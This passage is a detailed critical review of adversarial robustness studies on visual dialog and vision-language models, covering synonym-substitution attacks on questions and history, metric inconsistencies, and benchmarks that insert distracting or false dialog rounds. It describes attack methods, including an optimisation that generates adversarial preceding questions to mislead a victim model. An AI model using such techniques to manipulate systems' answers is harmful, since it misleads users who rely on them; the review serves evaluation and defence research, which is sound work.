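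In *Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue*, Massiceti, Dokania and colleagues (2018) represented each question and each answer as an average of word vectors, then used canonical correlation analysis, a statistical method from the 1930s, to learn which answers tend to go with which questions. Their system used neither the image nor the history. It had about 180,000 parameters, compared with roughly 20 million in the neural models of the time, and took two seconds to train.

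This system came close to the best models on mean rank, the average place of the reference answer in the list, but was far behind on other scores. On VisDial version 0.9, it ranked the reference answer in its top ten 58% of the time, compared with 68% to 72% for three neural models. In *Response to "Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue"*, Das, Parikh and Batra accused Massiceti and colleagues of cherry-picking mean rank. They also pointed out that the original VisDial paper had already shown the small gap between question-only and full models.

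Agarwal and colleagues tested the value of history more directly, and their results depend heavily on the metric. Before any training on relevance ratings, MCA-I had an NDCG of 59.9 and MCA-I-H had 60.3, a difference that was not statistically significant. MCA-I-VGH was the only history model that improved significantly on MCA-I. On R@1, the score behind Yu and Rieser's main comparison, the effect of history was not negligible, since MCA-I reached 46.0% and MCA-I-H reached 51.1%.

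Agarwal and colleagues also asked crowd workers whether they could answer VisDial questions from the image alone. They kept 885 questions on which at least two of three workers agreed. For 67% of these, the workers could answer confidently from the image, and for 11%, or 97 questions, they needed the earlier conversation. History was more useful on these 97 questions, a test set called VisDialConv. MCA-I, which doesn't use history, had an NDCG of 52.1, and the models with history scored between 53.0 and 55.5.

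The advantage of using history on VisDialConv looks even larger in R@1, at 41.65% for MCA-I and 47.63% for MCA-I-H, but these scores seem to cover all ten rounds of the 97 dialogs, including many questions that don't need the history. No whole number of questions out of 97 gives 41.65%, while 404 out of 970 does. The NDCG scores should be unaffected because only one question per dialog has relevance ratings.

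A gain of five points in R@1 from dialog history is surprisingly large if only about a tenth of the questions need the history. If the whole gain came from those questions, history would have to turn nearly half of them from wrong to right, so it must also help with other questions.

One likely reason is that history reveals how a particular person answers. Das and colleagues found that people use earlier answers as clues to the answerer's style, which helps them choose between similar candidates. Qi and colleagues found a similar pattern in models, which tended to favor answers about as long as the earlier ones. When they applied P1 to a simple model, it became worse at guessing the exact wording, with R@1 falling from 50.5% to 47.5%, but better at ranking all the acceptable answers, with NDCG rising from 57 to 62. *Modality-Balanced Models for Visual Dialogue* (2020) combined an image-only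 model with one that also used history, which scored well on both NDCG and recall.

Replacing a word in the question does not change the answerer's style. If the last three answers were "Yes, it is", a model may keep favoring that wording whether the question contains "house" or "residence". It would then look robust on R@1 partly because it imitates the answerer well.

NDCG offers a partial check because it gives credit to every acceptable wording. Under BERT-Attack, it drops by 10.7% for MCA-I and 8.4% for MCA-I-H. Under TextFooler, it drops by 12.4% and 9.9%. The gap between the models is much smaller than for R@1, where MCA-I's drop under BERT-Attack is nearly twice MCA-I-H's. But MCA-I's NDCG still drops more under both attacks, so imitation of style is probably not the whole explanation.

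### Is P1 really an image-only model?

Yu and Rieser label P1 as image-only, which would make it a counterexample to their claim. Its R@1 drops by 10.9% under BERT-Attack, the same as for MCA-I-VGH, which receives history. RvA, MCA-H, P1+P2 and SLG+KT all have larger drops. If P1 really receives no history, a model can be fairly robust without it.

However, the label does not fit the way Qi and colleagues describe P1. In their causal diagram of the task, the history can affect the answer directly, or indirectly by helping the model interpret the question, for instance by showing what "it" refers to. P1 removes only the direct effect. Qi and colleagues consider the indirect one legitimate.

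Their improved version of LF, an early visual dialog model, shows what remains. It processes the inputs in this order:

1. It uses the question to pick out the relevant parts of the history.
2. It uses the caption to weigh the words of the question, and the question to weigh the words of the caption.
3. It uses the weighted question and caption to weigh the regions of the image.
4. It adjusts those image weights again, using the question and the relevant history.
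5. It joins the resulting image vector and question vector and scores the answers.

The final vector in this version of P1 contains 2,560 numbers, of which 2,048 describe the image and 512 describe the question. None come directly from the history, but the history still affects both parts. The caption, which is part of the history, influences which question words count, and the earlier rounds influence which image regions count.

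Whether this applies to the model that Yu and Rieser attacked depends on which model they started from, which they don't specify. Qi and colleagues applied P1 to four models:

| Base model | What history can still influence under P1 | R@1 | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| LF, improved | weights of question words and image regions | 47.5 | 61.9 |
| RvA | weights of image regions | 48.0 | 61.0 |
| CoAtt | weights of question words | 46.8 | 60.3 |
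| HCIAE | no route in the published description | 46.7 | 60.1 |

Before the attack, Yu and Rieser's P1 has an R@1 of 48.8 and an NDCG of 60.0, which match none of the four models. Of the four, the image-only label would be right only for HCIAE.

P1 is therefore a weak counterexample, but correcting its label leaves MCA-I as the only victim model that certainly receives no history, so the general claim that history protects visual dialog models depends on one history-free model from one family. P1 adds little support for that claim either, because its design differs from the MCA models in many other ways.

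A better test would attack the same model with and without P1, which removes the direct route from history to answer. Qi and colleagues' experiments provide four such pairs, and attacking each pair would show what that route contributes to robustness. Removing history altogether would also require closing the remaining routes.

### One result per model

The attack results in Yu and Rieser's paper are single figures, without error bars or repeated training runs, so small differences between models may be due to chance. The item on descriptive statistics such as error bars is nevertheless ticked in the checklist published with the paper.

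On 2,064 questions, MCA-I loses 173 correct answers under BERT-Attack and MCA-I-H loses 99, a difference of 74. Treating the losses as independent random counts gives a standard error of roughly $\sqrt{173+99} \approx 16$ for that difference. The difference is more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to come from the choice of questions.

Among the history models, MCA-I-H loses 4.8 points and MCA-I-VGH loses 5.3. That difference is about ten questions, less than one standard error, so these results can't show whether late or early fusion is more robust.

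This calculation leaves out the randomness of training. Two copies of the same network can end up with different weaknesses if they start from different random values. Agarwal and colleagues' scores for the same five MCA designs give some idea of the variation. Their MCA-I-H has an R@1 of 51.1, compared with 50.0 in Yu and Rieser's experiment, and their MCA-I-VGH has 47.5, compared with 48.6. They also found MCA-I-H slightly more accurate than MCA-I-HGQ, whereas Yu and Rieser found the opposite.

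So differences of a point between runs seem normal. Under both attacks, MCA-I loses 3.6 points more than MCA-I-H, and it also loses more than each of the other three MCA models. History probably does help the models in this family, although a few more training runs of MCA-I would make the case much stronger.

### R@5 falls too far

BERT-Attack lowered MCA-I-H's R@1 by 4.8 points, from 50.0 to 45.2, and its R@5 by 11.9 points, from 81.4 to 69.5. These two drops could not both occur if the attack worked as Yu and Rieser describe it.

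By their definition, the reference answer starts in first place, so any drop out of the top five would lower R@1 as well as R@5, and R@5 could fall by at most 4.8 points. Yet R@5 falls by more points than R@1 for all ten models under both attacks.

The attack must also have lowered the reference answer's rank on questions that the model already got wrong. For example, if a substitution moved the reference answer from third place to eighth, R@5 would fall but R@1 would not change, because the answer wasn't in first place to begin with.

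The number of successful attacks is also hard to reconcile with the drop in R@1. Yu and Rieser report 198 successes in 2,064, or 9.6%. If each success had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, R@1 would have fallen by 9.6 points, but it fell by only 4.8, or 99 questions.

This isn't a misprint in a single row. Yu and Rieser report counts for seven versions of the attack on MCA-I-H, with different similarity thresholds and quality checks. The count is always about twice what the fall in R@1 implies:

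| Version of BERT-Attack | Reported successes | Questions implied by the fall in R@1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quality checks | 224 | 120 | 1.9 |
| Part-of-speech check only | 221 | 114 | 1.9 |
| Threshold 0.1 | 219 | 111 | 2.0 |
| Threshold 0.3 | 215 | 111 | 1.9 |
| Threshold 0.5 (standard) | 198 | 99 | 2.0 |
| Threshold 0.5 and grammar check | 190 | 95 | 2.0 |
| Threshold 0.7 | 135 | 62 | 2.2 |

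A simple explanation is that the program counted a success whenever the model's top answer changed, even if that answer was already wrong. MCA-I-H is right on half of the questions. If about half of the 198 changes affected correct answers, R@1 would lose 99 questions, as it did. This would also explain why the success rate and the relative drop in R@1 are both 9.6%.

This explanation is only an inference, and it contradicts Yu and Rieser's statement that an attack succeeds when the top answer differs from the reference answer. It also doesn't fully account for the fall in R@5, because 11.9 points is about 246 questions and there were only 198 successful attacks. Some unsuccessful attacks must have left a damaging word in the question, which is plausible because both methods normally keep the most harmful replacement even if it doesn't change the top answer.

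The scores may also differ because they cover different sets of questions. If R@1 covers all roughly 20,640 validation questions rather than 2,064, a fall of 4.8 points means about 990 fewer correct answers, and the mismatch becomes larger and changes direction. The attack code and the list of altered questions would show which questions each score covers.

This problem is less serious for the comparison between models. A fall in R@1 still means a net loss of correct answers, regardless of how the program counted successes. The falls in R@5, MRR and NDCG include damage to questions the model had already answered wrongly, so they measure the robustness of the whole ranking, not just the loss of correct answers that the attack definition suggests. The 9.6% success rate is not a reliable measure of the share of questions on which MCA-I-H went from right to wrong.

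### How the answers change

R@1 treats every lost answer the same, but some changes would matter much more to a user than others. Yu and Rieser print three examples from BERT-Attack on MCA-I-H:

| Original question | Replacement | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the mannequin a woman? | girl | No | Yes |
| Are there any pets in the photo? | animals | No pets or people | No |
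| What color is the plane? | colour | White | Not sure |

The first is a reversal, which Yu and Rieser consider the maximum success for an attacker. A user who trusts the model would believe the opposite of its original answer. Here, though, the new answer might be correct, because "woman" and "girl" are not full synonyms. A child-sized mannequin could be a girl but not a woman.

In the second example, the model switches from an unusually worded reference answer to a plain "No", which means nearly the same thing. A user would hardly notice, but R@1 counts the change as a failure, as it would a change from "yes" to "yep".

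In the third example, the model's answer changes from a definite one to "Not sure". The user loses information but isn't misled, and could rephrase the question. This is the clearest failure of the three because the new spelling doesn't change the question's meaning.

MCA models tend to give noncommittal answers after training on relevance ratings. Agarwal and colleagues found that at least 13% of MCA-I-H's top answers on VisDialConv were noncommittal. But this training probably did not cause the change to "Not sure", because Yu and Rieser seem to have attacked the model from before that step. Their version started with an R@1 of 50%, whereas the training lowered the R@1 of MCA-I-H from 51% to 27%.

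Yu and Rieser don't report how often each kind of change occurs. Many reversals are possible, since about 40% of the answers in the training data are simply "yes" or "no", but the data also contains many answers that differ only in wording. The 4.8-point fall in R@1 could therefore consist mostly of serious errors or include many harmless rewordings. Someone would have to sort the changed answers by hand to find out.

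### Are the new words missing from the vocabulary?

A model that correctly answers a question about the color of a plane may fail when "color" is spelled "colour", possibly because models of this kind have a fixed vocabulary. Each word in the vocabulary has its own vector, and the program typically replaces any other word with a single marker for unknown words. Qi and colleagues included only words that occur at least five times in the VisDial training set, which left 11,319 words.

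If "colour" were missing from the list, the model would receive something like "What (unknown word) is the plane?" That could be a question about the plane's make, size or airline, so "Not sure" would be a sensible reply. The attack would in effect have deleted a word instead of replacing it with a synonym. Differences between British and American English make up about a third of the successful substitutions, so such gaps could affect the results considerably.

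This is a hypothesis, and for "colour" there is some evidence against it. One of the VisDial questions that Massiceti and colleagues print as examples is "What colour is the bear?" They worked in Oxford and may have changed the spelling, but if they copied it faithfully, the British form occurs in the dataset. The training set has more than 1.2 million questions, so even a very rare spelling could easily appear five times. Rarer replacements such as "retailers" may be more likely to fall outside the list.

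A word on the list can also have a poor vector. Agarwal and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both started with GloVe vectors, which come from large collections of ordinary text, so "color" and "colour" probably begin close together. If training then adjusts the vectors, it changes the one for "color" many thousands of times and the one for "colour" only rarely. The two could move far enough apart that the rest of the network responds to them differently. Yu and Rieser did not test this either.

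Both versions of the hypothesis are easy to check. One could count how often each replacement word occurs in the training questions and see whether attacks with rare words succeed more often. One could also give "colour" the vector of "color" and repeat the attack. If the model answered "White" again, the cause would be its word list or word vectors, and converting British spellings to American ones in the input would fix it. If rare words were no more harmful than common ones, the weakness would have to lie in how the model combines the words of the question with the image and the history.

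## What happens when the dialog history itself is altered

Dialog history seems to protect a model when an attacker changes the question, but an attacker can also change the history. Yu and Rieser also ran their synonym search on the full history (the caption and all earlier questions and answers) and found that it hardly ever changed the model's top answer. They therefore measured a weaker effect, the drop in the model's certainty.

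### Measuring uncertainty

Yu and Rieser call their measure perplexity and print it as

$$\mathrm{PPL}(F(X), Y) = -\sum_X F(X)\log_2 Y$$

They compute it once with the original history and once with the altered one, and report the difference.

Perplexity normally takes two steps. The first is the cross-entropy between the correct distribution $p$ and the model's distribution $q$, summed over the possible answers $a$. The second raises 2 to that power:

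$$H(p,q) = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 q(a), \qquad \mathrm{PPL} = 2^{H(p,q)}$$

With a single reference answer, the cross-entropy $H$ is $-\log_2$ of the probability the model gives to that answer. If the probability is 0.25, the cross-entropy is 2 bits and the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely answers.

The printed formula stops after the first step, so it has the form of a cross-entropy. It also swaps the prediction and the label, and sums over inputs instead of answers. Taken literally, it would require the logarithm of zero for each of the 99 candidates that are not the reference answer.

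The results suggest that the program computed a perplexity rather than a cross-entropy in bits. Before the attack, MCA-H (the model that receives the history but no image) had a value of 53.2. As a cross-entropy in bits, this would mean that the reference answer typically had a probability of about one in ten quadrillion, which is hardly possible for a model that ranks it first 46% of the time. As a perplexity, it would mean a typical probability of about 1.9%, which is still low, but a few very bad predictions can greatly lower this kind of average.

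After the attack, the value rose from 53.2 to 60.0 for MCA-H and from 49.5 to 51.9 for MCA-I-H, which also receives the image. If these are true perplexities, the typical probability of the reference answer fell by about 11% for MCA-H and 5% for MCA-I-H. Values rose by 2.8 for MCA-I-HGQ, 3.0 for RvA, 0.7 for SLG and 0.3 for SLG+KT.

The scores of two models, MCA-I-VGH (52.3) and P1+P2 (77.0), did not change. Yu and Rieser attribute the first result to MCA-I-VGH's encoder, which uses only one round of history. This is only a partial explanation, because the search looks for the most influential words and should have found some in that round if the model relied on it. They do not explain the P1+P2 result.

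They also left out P1, which they class as an image-only model. Attacking its history would have been a simple check of that label, since changes to the history cannot affect the output of a model that doesn't receive it.

The increases in perplexity are partly a product of the method. For these attacks, Yu and Rieser counted a substitution as successful once it lowered the probability of the reference answer. Searching for such substitutions will nearly always raise perplexity, so the size of the increase is more informative than the fact that there was one.

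Yu and Rieser took the perplexity measure from a 2019 paper by Sankar and colleagues, which studied whether neural dialog systems use the conversation history effectively. Perplexity suits that question because changing the history will not affect a system that ignores it. A large increase in perplexity therefore shows that a model depends on the history, but not that the history makes the model robust.

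### Which part of the history the attack chose

On MCA-I-H, the attack targeted the caption in 44.9% of cases. Yu and Rieser's table lists 30.8% for the user's questions and 24.3% for the system's answers, but they reverse these two figures in the text. The table is more plausible because questions are longer than answers, and many answers are just "yes" or "no", which leaves a synonym search little to replace.

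Yu and Rieser conclude that the caption is the most vulnerable part of the history and therefore the most informative. The strength of this evidence depends on how often a random choice would have hit the caption. The caption of their street scene has ten words. According to Das and colleagues, an average round adds about eight words, five in the question and three in the answer. The caption is the whole history in the first round but only about an eighth by the tenth. Averaged over all ten rounds, a randomly chosen word would come from the caption about 33% of the time.

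The caption's actual share is 44.9%, above the expected 33%, so the attack seems to favor the caption, though less strongly than the raw percentage suggests. The 33% estimate doesn't account for the fact that the attack skips stop words. These are especially common in questions, so the caption's expected share could be a little higher.

### Does the uncertainty support the redundancy explanation?

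Yu and Rieser say the rise in uncertainty confirms that history makes models more robust, and they attribute this robustness to redundant information in the caption.

The rise in uncertainty shows that most of these models use their history, but it doesn't show that the history is redundant. Suppose a caption mentions a red house and the user asks, "What color is the house?" If an attacker changes "red" to "crimson" in the caption, the model may become only slightly less certain, because the image still shows the color. If the user instead asks, "What color is it?", the word "house" in the history may be the only clue to what "it" means. Changing that word would also make the model less certain, even though nothing else in the input repeats the information. Uncertainty can therefore rise whether or not the history is redundant, and it would probably rise less when the history is redundant.

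The comparison between MCA-H and MCA-I-H is more useful. Perplexity rises by 6.8 for MCA-H, which doesn't use the image, and by 2.4 for MCA-I-H, which does, as we would expect if the image can make up for damaged history. But these results offer only modest support for that explanation, because they are single results from two differently built models.

Redundancy could also explain why the top answer hardly ever changes, but there are two other possible reasons. First, most VisDial questions do not need the history. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, crowd workers needed it for only 11% of the questions they agreed on. Second, a single substitution changes a much smaller share of a long history than of a question, since one word is about a sixth of an average question but only a fiftieth of a history with five earlier rounds.

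Yu and Rieser attacked only one input at a time. Altering the question and the caption together would directly test whether the caption replaces what the question has lost. If it does, the combined attack should reduce accuracy by more than the sum of the reductions from the two separate attacks.

### Replacing the words a question refers to

An attack is more likely to do damage if it targets questions that need the history. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2022) targeted such questions in *The Dialog Must Go On*, using VisDialConv, the 97 questions that Agarwal and colleagues had found to depend on the earlier conversation. One is "Can you tell what it is for?"

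Their coreference attack replaces the words in the history that refer to the things the question is about. It works in three steps:

1. A program for coreference resolution, which finds expressions that refer to the same thing, picks out the relevant nouns and pronouns in the history.
2. The attack looks up synonyms for them in the counter-fitted word vectors that TextFooler also uses.
3. It replaces each word with its nearest neighbor.

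Kang and colleagues always used the nearest neighbor because they found that other synonyms damaged the meaning of the history. As they describe it, the attack never queries the victim model to find the most harmful replacement, so it is closer to a test of ordinary rewording than to a search for the worst case.

The second, cruder attack masks a random 10% to 40% of the words or word pieces in the history and uses BERT to fill the gaps. Because the original words are hidden from BERT, its replacements can change the facts as well as the wording.

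Kang and colleagues used both attacks to test generative self-training, a way of enlarging the training data. They first trained two models on VisDial, one to ask questions and one, the teacher, to answer them. These models then generated ten-round dialogs about 3.6 million images from the web. A third model, the student, learned from the original data and the synthetic answers for which the teacher's confidence was high enough. During training on the synthetic dialogs, they hid 15% of the words and image regions, which might make the student less dependent on any single word. They ran the cycle three times, increasing the data from 1.2 million question-answer pairs to about 12.9 million.

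The table gives NDCG on VisDialConv for the teacher and the final student:

| Change to the history | Teacher | Student | Student's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.55 | 59.30 | 2.75 |
| Coreference attack | 52.60 | 55.44 | 2.84 |
| 10% random replacement | 54.69 | 57.25 | 2.56 |
| 20% random replacement | 52.86 | 55.10 | 2.24 |
| 30% random replacement | 49.41 | 52.11 | 2.70 |
| 40% random replacement | 45.04 | 48.00 | 2.96 |

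The coreference attack lowers NDCG by about four points for both models, or 7.0% for the teacher and 6.5% for the student. Replacing a fifth of the history at random does about as much damage, so the words that a question refers to seem to matter more than others.

Kang and colleagues conclude that self-training makes the model more robust to these attacks. The student does score higher under every attack, but it was already 2.75 points ahead on the unaltered history, and its lead stays between 2.2 and 3.0 points throughout. Self-training produced a better model that loses about as much as the teacher when the history changes. (Its effect on attacks against the image was far larger.)

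With only 97 questions, even the students' lead over the teacher is uncertain. Without an attack, the students from the first and third training cycles scored 58.63 and 59.30, but the student from the second scored 56.92, less than half a point above the teacher.

These results are consistent with Yu and Rieser's finding that the top answer hardly ever changes, because NDCG can fall when acceptable answers move down the list even if the top answer stays the same. Kang and colleagues also selected questions for which the history matters, and their attack could replace several words. The same attack would probably do less damage on ordinary VisDial questions.

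### A synonym attack that raised the score

In *Evaluation of the Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based Visual Dialog System* (2024), Yu, Cheng and Chu applied the coreference attack to BLIP-2, a vision-language model that connects an image encoder to a large language model. They used the model zero-shot, without training it on VisDial, and ranked the 100 candidates by the probability the model assigned to each. In their example, the attack changes "how many are adults?" to "how many are grownup?" and the answer "1 adults" to "1 grownup".

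The attack raised NDCG from 13.9 to 16.8. Yu and colleagues suggest that the synonyms helped the language model complete the meaning of the history, and conclude that models of this kind are robust against the attack.

BLIP-2's starting NDCG of 13.9 is too low to support this conclusion. Models trained on VisDial usually score between 50 and 75. BLIP-2 ranked the reference answer first for 15.9% of the questions and in the top ten for 23.2%, which leaves 7.3% in places two to ten. Keeping its first choice and ordering the other 99 candidates at random would have given 7.6%, so below first place its ranking of the reference answer was no better than chance. An attack can't do much harm to a ranking like this, and a change in its NDCG is hard to interpret.

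A rise from 13.9 to 16.8 is also an increase of about a fifth, whereas a robust model's score should stay roughly the same when synonyms replace a few words. BLIP-2 may be sensitive to the wording of the history in a way that happened to help. For example, a language model may give higher scores to candidates that repeat words from the conversation, and the replacements would change which candidates benefit. Yu and colleagues report only NDCG after the attack, for one version of the model, so their results don't show whether the first-place answers also improved.

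### When the earlier conversation is a distraction

More recent studies of vision-language models usually change what the history is about instead of swapping synonyms. It is important to keep three kinds of change apart. Take a history that describes a red house:

- **Synonymous history** calls the house a "home". The facts are the same, and so is the right answer to the next question.
- **Distracting history** adds a round about something else, such as a red car in the same picture. Nothing in it need be false, but the extra words may influence the next answer.
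- **False history** describes the house as blue. If the next question is about the blue house, the model has to notice that the conversation and the image disagree.

A model can handle synonyms well and still accept a false description, so results for one kind do not carry over to another.

Park, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Dialogue Hallucination for Large Vision Language Models via Adversarial Instruction Tuning*, studied distraction with a benchmark called EvalDial, which they built by inserting a question-answer round before the test questions of existing datasets. Three of the datasets contain questions about images and three contain captioning tasks. The inserted question can be general ("What is the dominant color in the image?"), random and unrelated to the image, or adversarial. The model under test answers the inserted question itself, so its mistakes can become part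 of the history.

Park and colleagues generated the adversarial questions with a second vision-language model, which they prompted for a dialog about the image, suggesting topics such as background and colors. The attack adds small random changes to the numerical representation of these topic words, generates a question, and checks how the victim answers the test question. If the answer has moved further from the correct one, the attack keeps the change and continues from there. The generator's weights stay fixed, which helps keep the questions natural and related to the picture. In one example, a preceding round contains the word "red", and the victim then gives the color of a person's hair as red.

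The table shows the average relative drop in question-answering accuracy and in a standard caption score after one round is inserted into the dialog history. The tuned model in the last two rows has the same architecture as LLaVA-1.5 but received the extra training described below.

| Model and task | General | Random | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4, questions | 18.2% | 35.1% | 37.7% |
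| InstructBLIP, questions | 2.9% | 3.7% | 7.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, questions | 2.5% | 1.7% | 13.1% |
| MiniGPT-4, captions | 10.6% | 19.9% | 43.5% |
| InstructBLIP, captions | 52.8% | 50.4% | 59.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5, captions | 2.4% | 3.4% | 21.0% |
| Tuned model, questions | 1.0% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Tuned model, captions | 0.8% | 3.3% | 1.4% |

The largest drop was 59.6%, for InstructBLIP's captions, but little of it came from the adversarial search. A harmless general question alone caused a 52.8% drop, so the model seems to have trouble writing a caption after any conversation. LLaVA-1.5 demonstrates the attack better, because its performance holds up well after general and random rounds but drops by 13.1% and 21.0% after adversarial ones. Adding more adversarial rounds made little difference. On one of the question datasets, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy was 55.8% with no dialog, 49.0% after one adversarial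 round and 48.5% after four.

Park and colleagues also used gradients of the answer's probability to measure how strongly the dialog influenced each answer compared with the image. In LLaVA, the dialog's share of this influence averaged 0.37 for answers that the adversarial rounds had made wrong and 0.19 for answers that were still right. This correlation fits their view that the model relies too heavily on the conversation, but it does not prove that the dialog's greater influence caused the errors.

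Their remedy, adversarial instruction tuning, adds distracting rounds to the training dialogs. It masks the answers in those rounds from the training loss, so the model learns to answer the real questions despite the distraction without learning to produce the distracting answers. On IconQA, a dataset of questions about diagrams, accuracy under adversarial dialog was 47.8% with masking and 29.8% without it.

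Some of the improvement may come from familiarity, because the added training data came from five of the six datasets in the table. The sixth, a set of strange images called WHOOPS, is a fairer test. On WHOOPS, the adversarial rounds lowered LLaVA-1.5's caption score from 39.7 to 34.8, but the tuned model's only from 42.8 to 42.2. Park and colleagues tested this on one 7-billion-parameter architecture that is now several generations old.

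### When the earlier conversation is false

In *MM-Snowball*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether one false statement leads to more errors later in a conversation. Their benchmark has 4,992 six-turn dialogs, and they used 2,000 for testing. The first two turns are questions about objects and details in the image. The third is a question that assumes something false, such as why an object that isn't there is running. The fourth refers back to the false detail with a pronoun such as "it", and the fifth requires the model to reason from that detail. The sixth is an instruction to look closely at the image again. GPT-5 judged whether each answer matched the reference.

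These are the percentages of correct answers for five of the eleven models:

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.4 | 31.6 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 33.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3 | 35.0 | 51.0 | 24.3 | 10.6 | 74.4 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0 | 39.0 | 46.7 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 77.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.1 | 37.5 | 61.3 | 59.5 | 65.2 | 76.4 |
| Seed-1.6 | 65.6 | 37.8 | 69.3 | 64.0 | 62.6 | 78.3 |

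The models reject the false detail at similar rates at first, then diverge. By turn five, LLaVA-1.5 almost never rejects it, while Kimi K2.5 does as well as it did on turn one. But even the best models are inconsistent over a whole dialog. Seed-1.6 answered turns three, four and five all correctly in only 41.7% of dialogs, and GPT-5 in 23.3%.

Jiang and colleagues infer that the accumulating text suppresses what the model has seen in the image, and that the model uses the image again when directed back to it in turn six. The recovery shows that the models can still use the image, but the decline is harder to attribute to history because the kind of question changes every turn. Accuracy falls by 27 to 30 points between turns one and two for these five models, before the planned false premise appears, and the more detailed questions of turn two may well be the main reason. Asking the turn-five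 question after a clean history would separate the effect of the question from that of the conversation.

The results also depend on where the earlier answers come from. If the benchmark supplies answers that already accept the false detail, it tests whether a model can contradict a bad transcript. If each model's own answers fill the history, a model that rejects the false detail on turn three has a more accurate history for turns four and five, so the differences between models would grow. The published description does not specify which method Jiang and colleagues used.

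One proposed remedy needs no training. When the model is uncertain, the method feeds image information back into the network's inner layers and blends the model's usual prediction with one made without the history. It outperformed most competing methods, but the gains were tiny. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on turn five rose from 3.15% to 3.50%, or seven more correct answers in 2,000 dialogs.

*FPCO-Dialog* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models correct a false statement that is repeated unchanged. The benchmark has 1,080 images, each with ten questions about one object or person. The first three questions describe the target correctly. The other seven repeat one false description of its identity (calling a train a bus), an attribute (calling a green train red) or its location. Each model's own earlier answers stay in the history.

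Ma and colleagues' instructions for writing false identities rule out near-synonyms, such as changing "woman" to "girl". Yu and Rieser's examples of successful synonym attacks include this same change, in the question about the mannequin. It is a poor choice for either purpose, because Ma and colleagues wanted descriptions that were clearly wrong, while a synonym attack needs descriptions that are still correct.

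Across 20 models, the average correction rate was about 56% for false identities, 41% for false attributes and 15% for false locations. The differences between models were just as large:

| Model | False descriptions corrected |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29% |
| GPT-5 | 8% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored the answers. Their verdicts agreed well with those of two human annotators on a sample of 360, and leaving out each model's verdicts on its own answers did not change the ranking.

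A model can have a low correction rate without making many errors. When the user asked about the "bus on the tracks", GPT-5.4 replied that it appeared to be at a station platform, which is a useful answer if the user just chose the wrong word. Ma and colleagues call this cooperation and do not count it as a mistake. Their score doesn't distinguish between a model that detects the error but cooperates anyway and one that fails to detect it. GPT-5's score of 8% is therefore compatible with its much better results on MM-Snowball, where the judge required it to reject the false detail.

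The ranking of the three error types also depends partly on the benchmark's wording. Ma and colleagues tried two alternative sets of false descriptions on 30 images and three models. When they repeatedly mixed the two sets at random, the ranking of identity, attribute and location held in only 73% of the mixtures. Location errors still tended to get the fewest corrections, but the difference between identity and attribute errors was unreliable.

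The first false description appears in question four, after an entirely correct history, so comparing that answer with later ones shows what changes as the false description is repeated in the dialog. GPT-5.4 corrected 37% of the false descriptions in question four and an average of 28% over the next six questions. For ten of the 20 models, the correction rate fell by more than five percentage points between questions four and ten, with a largest drop of about 16 points. Jiang and colleagues believe the repeated false text makes the models rely less on the image, and this may be right. But a model that has already pointed out that the bus is a train may also leave out the correction later because it would be redundant. Comparing dialogs with and without an earlier correction would show which explanation fits better.

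## Automatic checks that make an attack harder to notice, and what they cost

The damage from a question attack depends on which replacements the attacker may use. An unrestricted search would produce many questions that are ungrammatical or mean something else, and a user or developer would soon notice. Yu and Rieser therefore restrict the search with a list of stop words, a filter for opposites, a part-of-speech check, a minimum similarity score and, in one version, a grammar checker. They ran BERT-Attack on MCA-I-H, the model that receives both the image and the history, to measure how each restriction except the filter for opposites affects the damage.

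### Stop words

Jin and colleagues took their list of stop words from two standard language-processing libraries and used it to preserve the text's grammar. Yu and Rieser's adaptation for visual dialog covers question words, pronouns, prepositions, negations and auxiliary verbs, as well as "see", "look" and "seem". The list also prevents some reversals of meaning, since the attack can't turn "on" into "off" or remove a "not".

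This protection reduces the attack's damage to the top answer by about a quarter. Without the list, the model's R@1 fell from 50.0% to 43.7%, a relative drop of 12.6%. With the list, it fell to 45.2%, a relative drop of 9.6%. Yu and Rieser keep the list because they found that replacing question words, prepositions or pronouns makes a question highly ungrammatical, although they print no examples. The average similarity score was almost the same with the list (0.748) and without it (0.744), so a high score is evidently weak evidence that a question is grammatical.

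The list had the opposite effect on the rest of the ranking. R@5 fell from 81.4% to 73.3% without the list and to 69.5% with it, and MRR fell by 10.3% without the list and by 14.4% with it. One possible reason, which Yu and Rieser did not test, is that replacing a noun or adjective can change the subject of the question and so reorder all the candidates, while replacing a small word may only swap "yes" and "no".

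The list doesn't seem to restrict the replacements, because in one of the printed examples the attack replaces "outside" with "beyond", which is on the list.

### Opposites and parts of speech

The antonym filter comes from Li and colleagues' attacks on sentiment classifiers, where replacing a word with its opposite is the substitution most likely to change the correct label. Replacing "table" with "chair" leaves a film review as positive as before, but in a question about a picture it can change the correct answer. No dictionary of antonyms would list that pair, so in visual dialog the filter catches a smaller share of the replacements that change the correct answer.

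Some true antonyms also got through. "Are they indoors?" became "Are they outdoors?", and "Are they titled?" became "Are they untitled?" Both examples already appear in the preprint, which does not mention the antonym filter that the published paper mentions. Either the filter was not active in those runs or its dictionary lacked these pairs.

The part-of-speech check uses an automatic tagger and accepts a replacement only if it belongs to the same word class as the original. It should reject changing "Is it red?" to "Is it reds?", because "reds" is a noun. It should allow replacing "indoors" with "outdoors", since both are adverbs, and Yu and Rieser give this example for the version with the check on.

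The check also seems to compare only broad word classes. "Does the snow appears fresh?" passed, presumably because "appear" and "appears" are both verbs.

According to Chiang and Lee, TextFooler's part-of-speech rule lets nouns and verbs replace each other. If Yu and Rieser kept that rule, "confront" could replace "faces" even if the tagger labeled both words correctly, so the tagger may not have caused that substitution.

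### The similarity threshold

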